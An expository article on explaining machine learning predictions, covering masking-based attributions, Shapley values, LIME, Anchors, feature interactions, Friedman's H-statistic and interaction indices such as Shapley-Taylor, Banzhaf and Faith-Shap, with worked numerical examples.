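# Explaining feature interactions, sequence order and image regions in the predictions of machine learning models

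## Explaining one prediction by removing parts of the input

A post-hoc explanation describes why a machine learning model gave a particular output. It is made after training and does not change the model. Small models hardly need one, because anyone can read off how much each input counts in, for example, a linear model with five inputs. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees can't be read this way. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore treat an explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original one.

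The usual explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. A feature can be a column in a table of loan applicants, a word in a review, or a connected patch of similar pixels in an image, called a segment or, in many papers, a "superpixel". A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the diagnosis of one patient, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature with a large effect overall may have none near a given input, and vice versa.

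### Masking and the value function

Many explanation methods remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) traced 26 published methods back to this idea.

Most models cannot run on a partial input. A model trained on twenty columns, for example, needs twenty values. To remove a feature, the method therefore masks it by replacing its value with a stand-in, then runs the model on the altered copy. The unmasked features form a coalition, a term from cooperative game theory. The value function v(S) assigns an output to every coalition S. If the input is "not bad", then v("bad") is the model's output with "not" masked and "bad" left in place.

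An input with d features has 2^d coalitions, so twenty features give more than a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the limit for exact calculation at roughly twenty features. For larger inputs, methods mostly sample coalitions or exploit the structure of one particular kind of model.

### Choosing the replacement

The stand-in value is part of the definition of v, so different choices can give different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods set masked features to zero, some paint masked segments grey, and others blur them. Blurring leaves information behind. As Covert and colleagues observe, it does not remove a mountain from an image, and the output on the blurred copy still depends on the original pixels. For text, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) lists deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral stand-in such as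 a padding token or a zero vector. A special mask token is another common choice. Other methods draw replacement values from data and average the output over many draws.

When masked features are replaced with values drawn from data, those values can be drawn with or without regard to the unmasked features. The marginal version of v draws them from the training data and ignores the unmasked features, so in a loan model that uses age and years in employment, it can give a nineteen-year-old thirty years in work. The conditional version draws only values that are consistent with the unmasked features. This avoids the impossible applicant but requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to do well. The two versions agree only when the features are independent.

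A toy example from Sarpong and Commey shows that the choice of replacement values can change how credit is divided between inputs. A model multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 1, so the output is 1. If both replacement values are 0, keeping only x₂ gives v = 0 × 1 = 0, and the two inputs share the credit equally. If the replacement for x₁ is 1 instead, keeping only x₂ gives v = 1 × 1 = 1, and all the credit goes to x₂, even though the model and its prediction haven't changed.

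### Masked inputs and the training data

Whatever the replacement, the masked copy may be unlike anything in the training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of painting over the sky in a photograph with one uniform colour, which may change the prediction drastically even if the sky was unimportant. For text, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) consider a film review containing "It is not heartwarming" in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*. Removing "is" leaves "It not heartwarming", which real reviews rarely contain. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) filled masked segments with parts of another image chosen at random. They conceded that the results looked nothing like real pictures, but judged the explanations more robust than those from grey patches.

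Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to scoring features with strange inputs because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and we explain it by replacing the word with a mask token. The masked input is then always the lone mask token, which never occurred in that training, so the output on it depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings. Every score for that model is therefore a difference from a more or less arbitrary number. An older objection was that nobody can tell whether the output dropped because information went missing or because the input became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal think this objection is too weak, because for a given trained model, replacing the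 feature is unambiguously what changed the output.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also trained on masked inputs, adding to each batch a second copy of every input with at least half of its words masked. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to masking. This seems worthwhile for someone who can still retrain. It helps less with a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a simpler fix, a linear correction to the model's raw output scores. This was enough in the paper's experiments, but it may not work for some classes of model.

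### Shapley values

Once v is fixed, a method still has to turn 2^d numbers into one score per feature. The most popular way is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Start with everything masked, unmask the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature i has its turn. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders of unmasking:

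$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here N is the full set of d features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the full and the fully masked output. Interchangeable features must get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v must get zero. If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee built their SHAP method on this result. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't determine what should replace the masked features.

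Consider a model that rates the sentiment of a phrase, with positive numbers for praise. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Words left unmasked | Output v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

We can unmask the two words in either order. If "not" comes first, it moves the output from 0 to −1, a change of −1, and "bad" then moves it to +1, a change of +2. If "bad" comes first, it moves the output from 0 to −2, a change of −2, and "not" then moves it to +1, a change of +3. The average change is (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 for "not" and (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 for "bad".

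The scores add up to the output, as Shapley values always do, but they describe the model's behavior poorly. A reader would conclude that "not" is a mildly positive word and that "bad" did nothing, when in fact each word alone lowers the output and only the pair raises it. The scores also can't distinguish this model from one with v("not") = 1, v("bad") = 0 and v("not bad") = 1, where "not" is a positive word and "bad" has no effect. The Shapley values for that model are also 1 and 0.

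### LIME and Anchors

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model to the neighbourhood of one input. It makes many copies of the input with random words or segments masked, runs the original model on each, and fits a regression that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the scores. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits the number of non-zero coefficients, to ten in the paper's image example. LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee later showed that the regression returns them exactly with one particular set of weights and no cap on the coefficients. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is far from linear even close to the input, and that no pattern of present and absent segments can explain a model that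 labels sepia photographs "retro".

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for an if-then rule, called an anchor, instead of assigning scores. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts positive. A rule qualifies if its precision, the share of altered copies satisfying the rule that keep the original prediction, is at least 95%. The method estimates precision by sampling, so this guarantee holds only with high probability. Among qualifying rules, the method selects for wide coverage, the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing earlier rules. An anchor keeps "not" and "bad" together, which the Shapley values failed to do, but it doesn't measure how much each word contributed,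 and it gives no prediction for a sentence that lacks either word.

### Testing faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts what the model does when someone masks or changes the input. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed checking this on the masked copies themselves. A common measure is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors from using the scores to predict the model's outputs on a set of masked copies, divided by the sum of squared differences between the actual outputs and their mean. A perfect explanation gets 1, one that does only as well as always guessing the mean gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

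For "not bad", adding the Shapley values of the words present to v(nothing) = 0 gives predictions of 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four rows of the table. The method guarantees that the predictions for the empty and full phrases are correct, but the prediction for each single word is off by two. With equal weight on the four rows, R² is −0.6. The best linear fit keeps the scores 1 and 0 but lowers the starting point to −1, and its R² is still only 0.2.

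Deletion tests are less strict because they use only the ranking of the features. The tester masks the top-ranked features and measures how far the output falls, with a larger fall counting as better. Hase and colleagues use a version called Comprehensiveness, which masks between 5% and 50% of the words, and another test called Sufficiency, which keeps only that share and measures how much of the model's confidence remains. In the example, masking "not" takes the output from +1 to −2, while masking "bad" takes it to −1. The explanation passes because it ranks the two words correctly, even though it gives "bad" a score of zero and masking that word lowers the output by two points. A list of scores can therefore do well on a deletion test despite a poor R².

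Both kinds of test mask inputs, so every difficulty with replacements applies to them too. If a method masks with grey and the tester masks with blur, they are using different value functions, and a bad result may be due only to that difference. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about disagreements between methods, which are informative about the model only to the extent that the methods mask inputs in the same way. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

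Popular methods can also score poorly. Hase and colleagues gave each method the same computing budget on six text datasets and compared them with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. LIME, Anchors and the gradient-based method Integrated Gradients did not consistently beat random search. Only their own search procedure did. Its win is not very surprising because it optimises the test score directly, but the failure of the other methods is harder to dismiss.

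### What single-feature scores leave out

Even a faithful estimate of each feature's average contribution doesn't show how features combine. In "not bad", the separate effects of the words add up to −3, but the pair produces +1. Neither word alone accounts for the four-point difference, so recording it requires a score for the pair, called an interaction score. As the number of features grows, there are soon too many possible pairs and larger groups for anyone to read all their scores.

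Masking also doesn't show how word order affects a prediction. It leaves every remaining word where it was, so it never tests what would happen if the words changed places. Yet "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words and mean opposite things. The orders in the Shapley formula are the orders in which words are unmasked, not the order of the words in the text. Anchors ignore word order as well, so a rule that requires "not" and "bad" to be present applies to "bad, not funny" just as it does to "not bad".

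For images, the scores rank the segments but give no cut-off, so a reader cannot tell which segments together would have been enough for the decision. The sufficient set can be surprising. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a model did not need to see four legs or a head to label a photograph "zebra". A set of segments without them kept the label about 95% of the time, whatever image filled the rest.

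## What it means for two features to interact

Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the study of interactions back to nineteenth-century farming experiments at Rothamsted in England, in which researchers tried treatments in combination instead of one at a time. We can do a similar experiment on a single prediction by running the model with both features masked, with each one masked in turn, and with neither masked.

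### The pairwise interaction

With all other features masked, the interaction between features i and j is

$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

where ∅ stands for the fully masked input. The joint effect of the two features is v({i, j}) − v(∅), and subtracting their separate effects, v({i}) − v(∅) and v({j}) − v(∅), leaves this formula.

For "not bad", the interaction is 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. This is also how much "not" changes the effect of "bad", from −2 when "bad" is alone to +2 when "not" is already present. The model in which "not" is a positive word and "bad" has no effect has the same Shapley values but an interaction of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the interaction score distinguishes the two models.

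### Interactions in the presence of other features

Most inputs have more than two features, and the interaction between i and j can depend on which of the others are unmasked. The discrete derivative allows for this by adding a set T of other unmasked features to every term:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

It is positive if unmasking i increases the contribution of j, and negative if it decreases it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the definition to larger groups by repeating the step. For three features, we ask how much the third changes the interaction between the first two. For any group S this gives a sum with alternating signs:

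$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

Suppose a model outputs 1 if three particular features are all unmasked and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the first two is 0 when the third is masked and 1 when it is unmasked. An interaction index has to combine such values into one number, and indices differ mostly in how they do this.

The Möbius coefficient a(S) is the discrete derivative of S with T empty, so it measures what appears only when the whole group is present. Economists and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, a name that Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, also use. Adding up the coefficients of all the groups inside a coalition gives back the output for that coalition:

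$$v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} a(R)$$

For "not bad", the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the pair. They sum to 1, the output for the full phrase. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its group, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0, which explains the odd scores above.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example, the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with three independent features that each equal 1 and have a mean of 0. The first term contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes 2, which x₂ and x₃ share equally, so all three Shapley values are 1. Yet masking x₂ in the full input lowers the output from 3 to 1, while masking x₁ lowers it only to 2.

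A pair of features can interact even when its Möbius coefficient is zero. In the model that needs three features, every pair has a coefficient of zero, and only the group of three has a coefficient of 1. Tsang and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a group interacts unless the function is a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member. By this definition, every pair in that model interacts, and so do x₁ and x₂ in sin(x₁ + x₂), although the formula never multiplies them.

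### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the standard hard case for single-feature scores. The model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature we add first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both Shapley values, which average over the orders, are zero. Someone reading those scores would conclude that the model's output depends on neither feature, but removing either one from the full input changes the output from 0 to 1.

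The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Together with the coefficients of +1 for each feature, it reproduces all four outputs.

### The scale of the output

Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk of illness with two risk factors masked, 2% with either one unmasked, and 4% with both unmasked. The correct value of the interaction depends on the scale. In percentage points, it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a logarithmic scale, it is log 4 − log 2 − log 2 + log 1 = 0, because each factor doubles the risk whether or not the other is present.

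The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), written mainly from the perspective of epidemiology, shows this with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. On the additive scale the interaction is positive, because the combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than the baseline plus the two separate increases. On the ratio scale it is negative, because the combined risk is 41 times the baseline, while multiplying the two separate ratios gives about 53. The tutorial also points out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on some scale. Reporting only that two features interact is therefore not very informative.

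The right scale depends on the purpose. In another example from the tutorial, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Someone deciding whom to treat needs to compare the differences in cure rates rather than the ratios.

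For classifiers, interactions are usually measured in either the probability p or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A logistic regression without product terms has no interactions in log-odds but generally does have them in probabilities. When masking averages over many replacement values, the analyst must also choose whether to average log-odds or probabilities. If half the draws give log-odds of 0 and half give 4, the average log-odds is 2, a probability of about 88%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives about 74%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the two kinds of averaging generally define different value functions.

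Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the output. For example, "bad" lowers the output when it stands alone and raises it when "not" is present, and no increasing transformation can make both changes go in the same direction. The same is true of exclusive-or. The tutorial's term for this is a "crossover" interaction. A claim that two features have a crossover interaction is stronger than a claim about a gap of a percentage point.

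### The choice of replacement values

An interaction also depends on the values that replace masked features. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if both replacement values are 0. If the replacement for x₂ stays at 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 when x₁ is replaced with 1, and 1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −1 when x₁ is replaced with 2.

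Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives the general rule that a product term c·xᵢxⱼ has an expected interaction of c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the means of the replacement values. So a term with a negative coefficient can produce a positive interaction for someone who is above average on one feature and below average on the other.

### The model, the data and the world

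An interaction is a property of the function a model computes, whereas correlation is the tendency of two features to take related values in the data, and neither implies the other. A model that adds two correlated features has no interaction, while exclusive-or has one even if its inputs are independent coin flips.

Conditional masking can make correlated features appear to interact in the model when they don't. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂, the two features are always identical, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. For an input where both are 1, marginal masking gives an average output of 1 with both features masked, 1.5 with one masked and 2 with neither masked, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. With conditional masking, unmasking either feature also determines the other, so the average output is already 2 with only one masked. The interaction is then 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, although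 the model only adds the features. Marginal masking is better for questions about the model alone, but it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in the data.

A model may contain an interaction that is absent from the process that generated the data. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, explain how correlation between features causes this. If x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁ and the true outcome depends on x₁², a model that learns x₁x₂ instead predicts almost as well. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the interaction is real. For the same reason, *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) warns that a learned rule with several variables may reflect only their separate effects.

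Friedman and Popescu propose two remedies. For models built from decision trees, they make each tree more likely to split again on a variable it has already used, and so less likely to bring in a correlated one. They also create artificial datasets with no interactions in the target, retrain the full model on each, and check whether the interaction found in the real data is larger than those that appear by chance. This check is sensible, but it requires the training procedure as well as the finished model.

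Whether a spurious interaction matters depends on who is using the explanation. An auditor of a lender's model should want to see it because it can change the decision on a real loan application. A scientist studying borrowers would be wrong to treat it as a fact about them.

### Synergy and redundancy

Two features are synergistic if their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and redundant if their effects overlap. A model that outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 if either is masked (AND) has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A model that outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 if both are masked (OR) has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

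A positive interaction score means synergy and a negative one means redundancy only when the features raise the output. If "awful" and "dreadful" each lower a sentiment score by 2, and together they still lower it by only 2, the words are redundant, but their interaction score is −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +2.

Redundancy can come from the model, as with OR, or from correlated data, as when a model sums two identical features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) separates synergistic from redundant interactions when features are correlated. It notes that the Shapley value splits both kinds equally among the features involved, so the effects quickly become hard to tell apart in real data with larger interactions.

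### Substitution or switching off

A negative score can have more than one meaning, even when the features normally raise the output. Oh compares an OR model with an AND model whose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and count as high above 0.5. Masked inputs take random values.

| | OR, both inputs high | AND, first high and second low |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unmasked | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.5 |
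| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The OR and AND models have the same interaction. In both, the first input raises the output by 0.25 on its own and has no effect when the second is present. This is because the second input makes the first unnecessary in the OR model, while in the AND model the low second input keeps the first from having an effect. The cases differ only in the effect of the second input alone, which raises the output by 0.25 in the OR model and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND model.

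Oh's taxonomy uses this difference. For each feature i in the full set N, it compares the standalone effect, v({i}) − v(∅), with the in-context effect, v(N) − v(N \ {i}). It also uses the effect of all the other features without i, v(N \ {i}) − v(∅). The rules apply from top to bottom:

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects of the feature are negligible | A feature that the model ignores |
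| Standalone | The two effects are about equal | A feature in an additive model |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs | x₁ in 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ when x₂ is above 0.8 |
| Amplified | The effect is larger in context | AND with both inputs high |
| Redundant | The effect is smaller in context, and the other features alone supply at least half of what it lost | OR with both inputs high |
| Gated | The effect is smaller in context, and the other features do not make up for it | First input of AND when the second is low |

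In "not bad", the effect of each word changes sign when the other is present. The effect of "not" goes from −1 alone to +3 with "bad", and that of "bad" goes from −2 alone to +2 with "not".

Oh tested the labels by training random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on data from functions with known logic. The taxonomy correctly labelled 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones, and its overall accuracy was 86–88%. A baseline that used only a feature's own score and its interaction score got none of the redundant or gated cases right. This result exaggerates the baseline's weakness, because it had no rule for choosing between the two labels, and guessing at random would presumably have been right about half the time.

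The more informative comparison applied the same taxonomy to Shapley interaction scores, together with the summed scores of the other features. It did slightly better, scoring 88–91% overall in its best version. The useful part is therefore the taxonomy rather than Oh's way of estimating the effects, as Oh also concludes.

The labels depend on what counts as negligible. By default, an effect is negligible unless it exceeds a tenth of the output's standard deviation. Labels for the trained models agreed with labels for the true functions in about 95% of cases at that threshold, but in 60–70% at a hundredth of the standard deviation.

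On four real datasets, 45–57% of pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. These pairs come from only the 812 of 3,360 entries with a confident label other than "inactive", so the percentages probably overstate how often a reader would notice the difference. In one of the clearer cases, a model of medical insurance charges, smoking raised the predicted charge a great deal by itself. The other features amplified its effect for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and weakened it for those below 30. The labels do not identify the partner feature, and finding it takes a separate calculation of pairwise scores. Oh did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether the labels help people.

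### Friedman's H-statistic

The scores so far describe one prediction. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how strongly two features interact across a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence, the model's average output when some features have fixed values and the rest come from rows of the data. This is the marginal version of v, calculated for every row. After shifting each partial dependence function F to have a mean of zero, the statistic for features j and k over n rows is

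$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bigl[F_{jk}(x_{rj},x_{rk}) - F_j(x_{rj}) - F_k(x_{rk})\bigr]^2}{\sum_{r=1}^{n}F_{jk}(x_{rj},x_{rk})^2}$$

The numerator adds up the squared interactions, and the denominator adds up the squared joint effects. H² is 0 if the two features do not interact and 1 if neither has any average effect alone, as in exclusive-or with independent, evenly distributed inputs.

We can work through the formula with a house-price example from *Feature Interaction* (Molnar, 2025). A model values a small house in a bad location at 150,000, a small one in a good location at 200,000, a big one in a bad location at 250,000, and a big one in a good location at 400,000. If the four types are equally common, the mean is 250,000. Big houses average 75,000 above the mean, and houses in good locations average 50,000 above it. Adding both effects to the mean gives 375,000 for the big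 house in a good location, which is 25,000 too low. The sums for the other three types are also off by 25,000. H² is about 0.07, so the interaction accounts for roughly 7% of the variation. If we use the small house in a bad location as the baseline instead of the mean, the same interaction is 100,000.

A second version of the statistic compares one feature with all the others at once, which helps find features worth checking in pairs. Both versions work with any model, but they are slow. According to Molnar, the pairwise version takes up to 2n² model runs.

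The best-known weakness of H is how it handles correlated features. Because partial dependence uses marginal masking, it gives full weight to feature combinations that rarely occur in the data, and the model's unreliable predictions for them can produce a large H. The statistic can also exceed 1, which is hard to interpret.

H can also be misleading when its denominator is small, because two features that barely affect the output get a large H if most of their small effect is joint. Molnar suggests also looking at the square root of the numerator, which is in the units of the output. Friedman and Popescu had already proposed dividing by the variation of the whole model when only influential interactions matter.

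In Oh's synthetic tests, H² ranked the truly interacting pairs first on the true functions and on random forests. The share of true pairs among its top-ranked pairs fell to 54% for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks, while averages of the local interaction scores still ranked all the true pairs first. Most of these tests used independent features, so correlation can't be the main reason for the drop. Small denominators in H² are a plausible explanation, but Oh did not test it.

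## Dividing a prediction among features and their combinations

An interaction index gives a score to every group of up to k features. With k = 1, these scores are ordinary feature attributions. With k = 2, the index also scores every pair, so a model with 20 features gets 20 single-feature scores and 190 pair scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes a single-feature rule as an index that gives zero to all larger groups.

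The main indices combine a pair's discrete derivatives differently, so two of them can give the same pair in the same model scores with opposite signs.

### Why the Shapley axioms are no longer enough

The four conditions behind the Shapley value carry over to groups with little change. Tsai and colleagues call them linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Linearity means that when value functions are added together, their scores add too, and symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores. The dummy axiom now gives a score of zero to every group containing a feature that never affects v, and efficiency requires the scores of all groups, including single features, to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

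For single features, only one rule satisfies these conditions. The proof uses simple value functions, each equal to 1 when all members of some group R are unmasked and 0 otherwise. Any v is a sum of these functions weighted by the Möbius coefficients, so by linearity their scores determine the scores for v. Suppose R has three members. The dummy axiom gives zero to every feature outside R, symmetry gives the members equal scores, and efficiency makes each score 1/3.

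If pairs also have scores, symmetry gives each of the three features the same score s and each of the three pairs the same score q. Efficiency then requires only that 3s + 3q = 1. We could choose s = 1/3 and q = 0, s = 0 and q = 1/3, or s = −1/6 and q = 1/2 and still satisfy all four axioms. An index therefore needs a further requirement to determine the scores, and some indices also drop efficiency.

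For k = 2, the four indices below compute the pair score as a weighted average of the discrete derivative Δᵢⱼv(T) over the sets T of other unmasked features, but they use different weights. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the derivative is the same for every T and the indices agree on all pairs. Their disagreements come from these larger interactions, which get no scores of their own when only single features and pairs are scored.

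### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens characterised the oldest of the four in 1999. They kept linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, dropped efficiency for groups, and added a recursive axiom. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains that axiom in words: the interaction within a group S is the interaction among S without j when j is present, minus the same interaction when j is absent. For "not bad" this gives the pair the same score of 4 as before. Once the single scores are Shapley values, the axiom determines the scores of all larger groups:

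$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives an equivalent procedure. It merges the members of S into one artificial feature, puts this and the remaining features in a random order, and takes the discrete derivative of S with T equal to the set of features before the merged one. I(S) is the average of this derivative over all orders. For a pair, every possible size of T gets the same total weight, 1/(d − 1).

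The drawback is that the scores don't generally add up to the output. The scores for single features are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the output, so the total is wrong unless the scores for larger groups cancel out. For "not bad", the two words score 1 and 0 and the pair scores 4, for a total of 5, while the output is 1.

Tsai and colleagues also object to the recursive axiom, because they think it mainly serves to guarantee uniqueness. This seems too harsh for pairs, because the axiom follows the usual definition of an interaction. The more serious problem is that the scores need not add up to the prediction, at least for a reader who expects them to be shares of it.

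### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set T the same weight:

$$I_B(S) = \frac{1}{2^{d-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T)$$

Weighting every coalition equally gives medium-sized coalitions most of the total weight, because there are far more of them. With twenty features, about 96% of coalitions have between 6 and 14 members. The index therefore mainly reflects how the model behaves when about half of the features are masked, and the model's behavior close to the original input has very little effect on it.

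This index does not satisfy efficiency even for single features. It satisfies a different condition, generalised 2-efficiency, under which merging two features gives the merged feature the sum of their scores. In the model that needs three features, each has a Banzhaf score of 1/4. If we merge two of them, the model needs two features, and the merged one scores 1/2, the sum of the two original scores. Shapley values do not satisfy this condition, because two features that score 1/3 each become one that scores 1/2 instead of 2/3. The condition is useful when the division into features is arbitrary, as when a language model's software splits one word into two pieces.

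*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) makes the fullest case for the index. It shows that the index is the only one to satisfy symmetry, monotonicity, generalised 2-efficiency, and a condition that fixes the score of the full set N at its Möbius coefficient. Monotonicity requires a group's score to be larger in one model than in another if the group's discrete derivative is at least as large in the first model for every T and larger for some T. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, and the two indices that follow do not always satisfy it.

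The Banzhaf index can also be justified without axioms about sharing. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) recall that the index comes from the polynomial that best approximates v by least squares when all coalitions count equally. They extend this result to coalitions with unequal weights.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

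Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the scores to add up again, so they restored efficiency and dropped the recursive axiom. To get a unique answer they added an interaction distribution axiom. It concerns models that respond only when all members of a group R are present, and it gives zero to every smaller group inside R that has fewer than k members. The result is

$$I_{ST}(S) = \begin{cases} a(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{d} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

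With k = 2, the score of a single feature is its effect when all other features are masked. For a pair, we put the features in a random order and take T to be the features that come before both members. Usually there are few of these, so small sets T get most of the weight. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here, groups smaller than k get the derivatives at the fully masked input, and groups of size k get the remainder.

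The paper's main argument is an example with three features that each add 1 to the output, plus a bonus c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, so the pairs together account for exactly c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, which adds up to 1.5c. This overcount grows with the number of interacting features. For a model that outputs 1 only when all n features are present, the index's pair scores add up to n/2.

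Subtracting half of each pair's score from the single scores of both members could correct the total, but Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the single scores can then have the wrong sign. They give the corrected score in the example as 1 − c/3, but their definition yields 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. Their objection still holds, because a feature that always raises the output gets a negative score once c exceeds 6.

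Their second example is the majority function, which for three features outputs 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero and the group of three a score of −2. As the number of features increases, the total of its scores over all groups grows in size without limit and alternates in sign, although the output is never more than 1. Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 gives each feature zero and each pair 1/3, which they find more sensible because a majority depends entirely on combinations of features.

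The complaint about the growing total is fair, but the zeros are easier to defend. If the third feature is absent, the other two produce a majority only together, so their discrete derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the third is present, either of them is enough, and the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Zero is an accurate average of these two values. Shapley-Taylor gets +1/3 only because it gives the first case twice the weight of the second.

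Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried their index on a neural network that scores film reviews. In one review, the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in output. They scored only pairs among words that an attribution method had ranked highly, so they could have missed a pair of words with low individual scores.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from a different property of the Shapley value. As noted earlier, a linear regression on masked inputs returns Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Faith-Shap keeps those weights and lets the regression include groups of up to k features:

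$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{L \subseteq S,\,|L| \le k} E(L)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the scores must reproduce those two outputs exactly, which is the efficiency axiom. Among all indices that solve a regression of this kind, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. For k = 2 the solution is

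$$E(\{i,j\}) = a(\{i,j\}) + \sum_{R \supset \{i,j\}} \frac{6}{|R|(|R|+1)}\,a(R)$$

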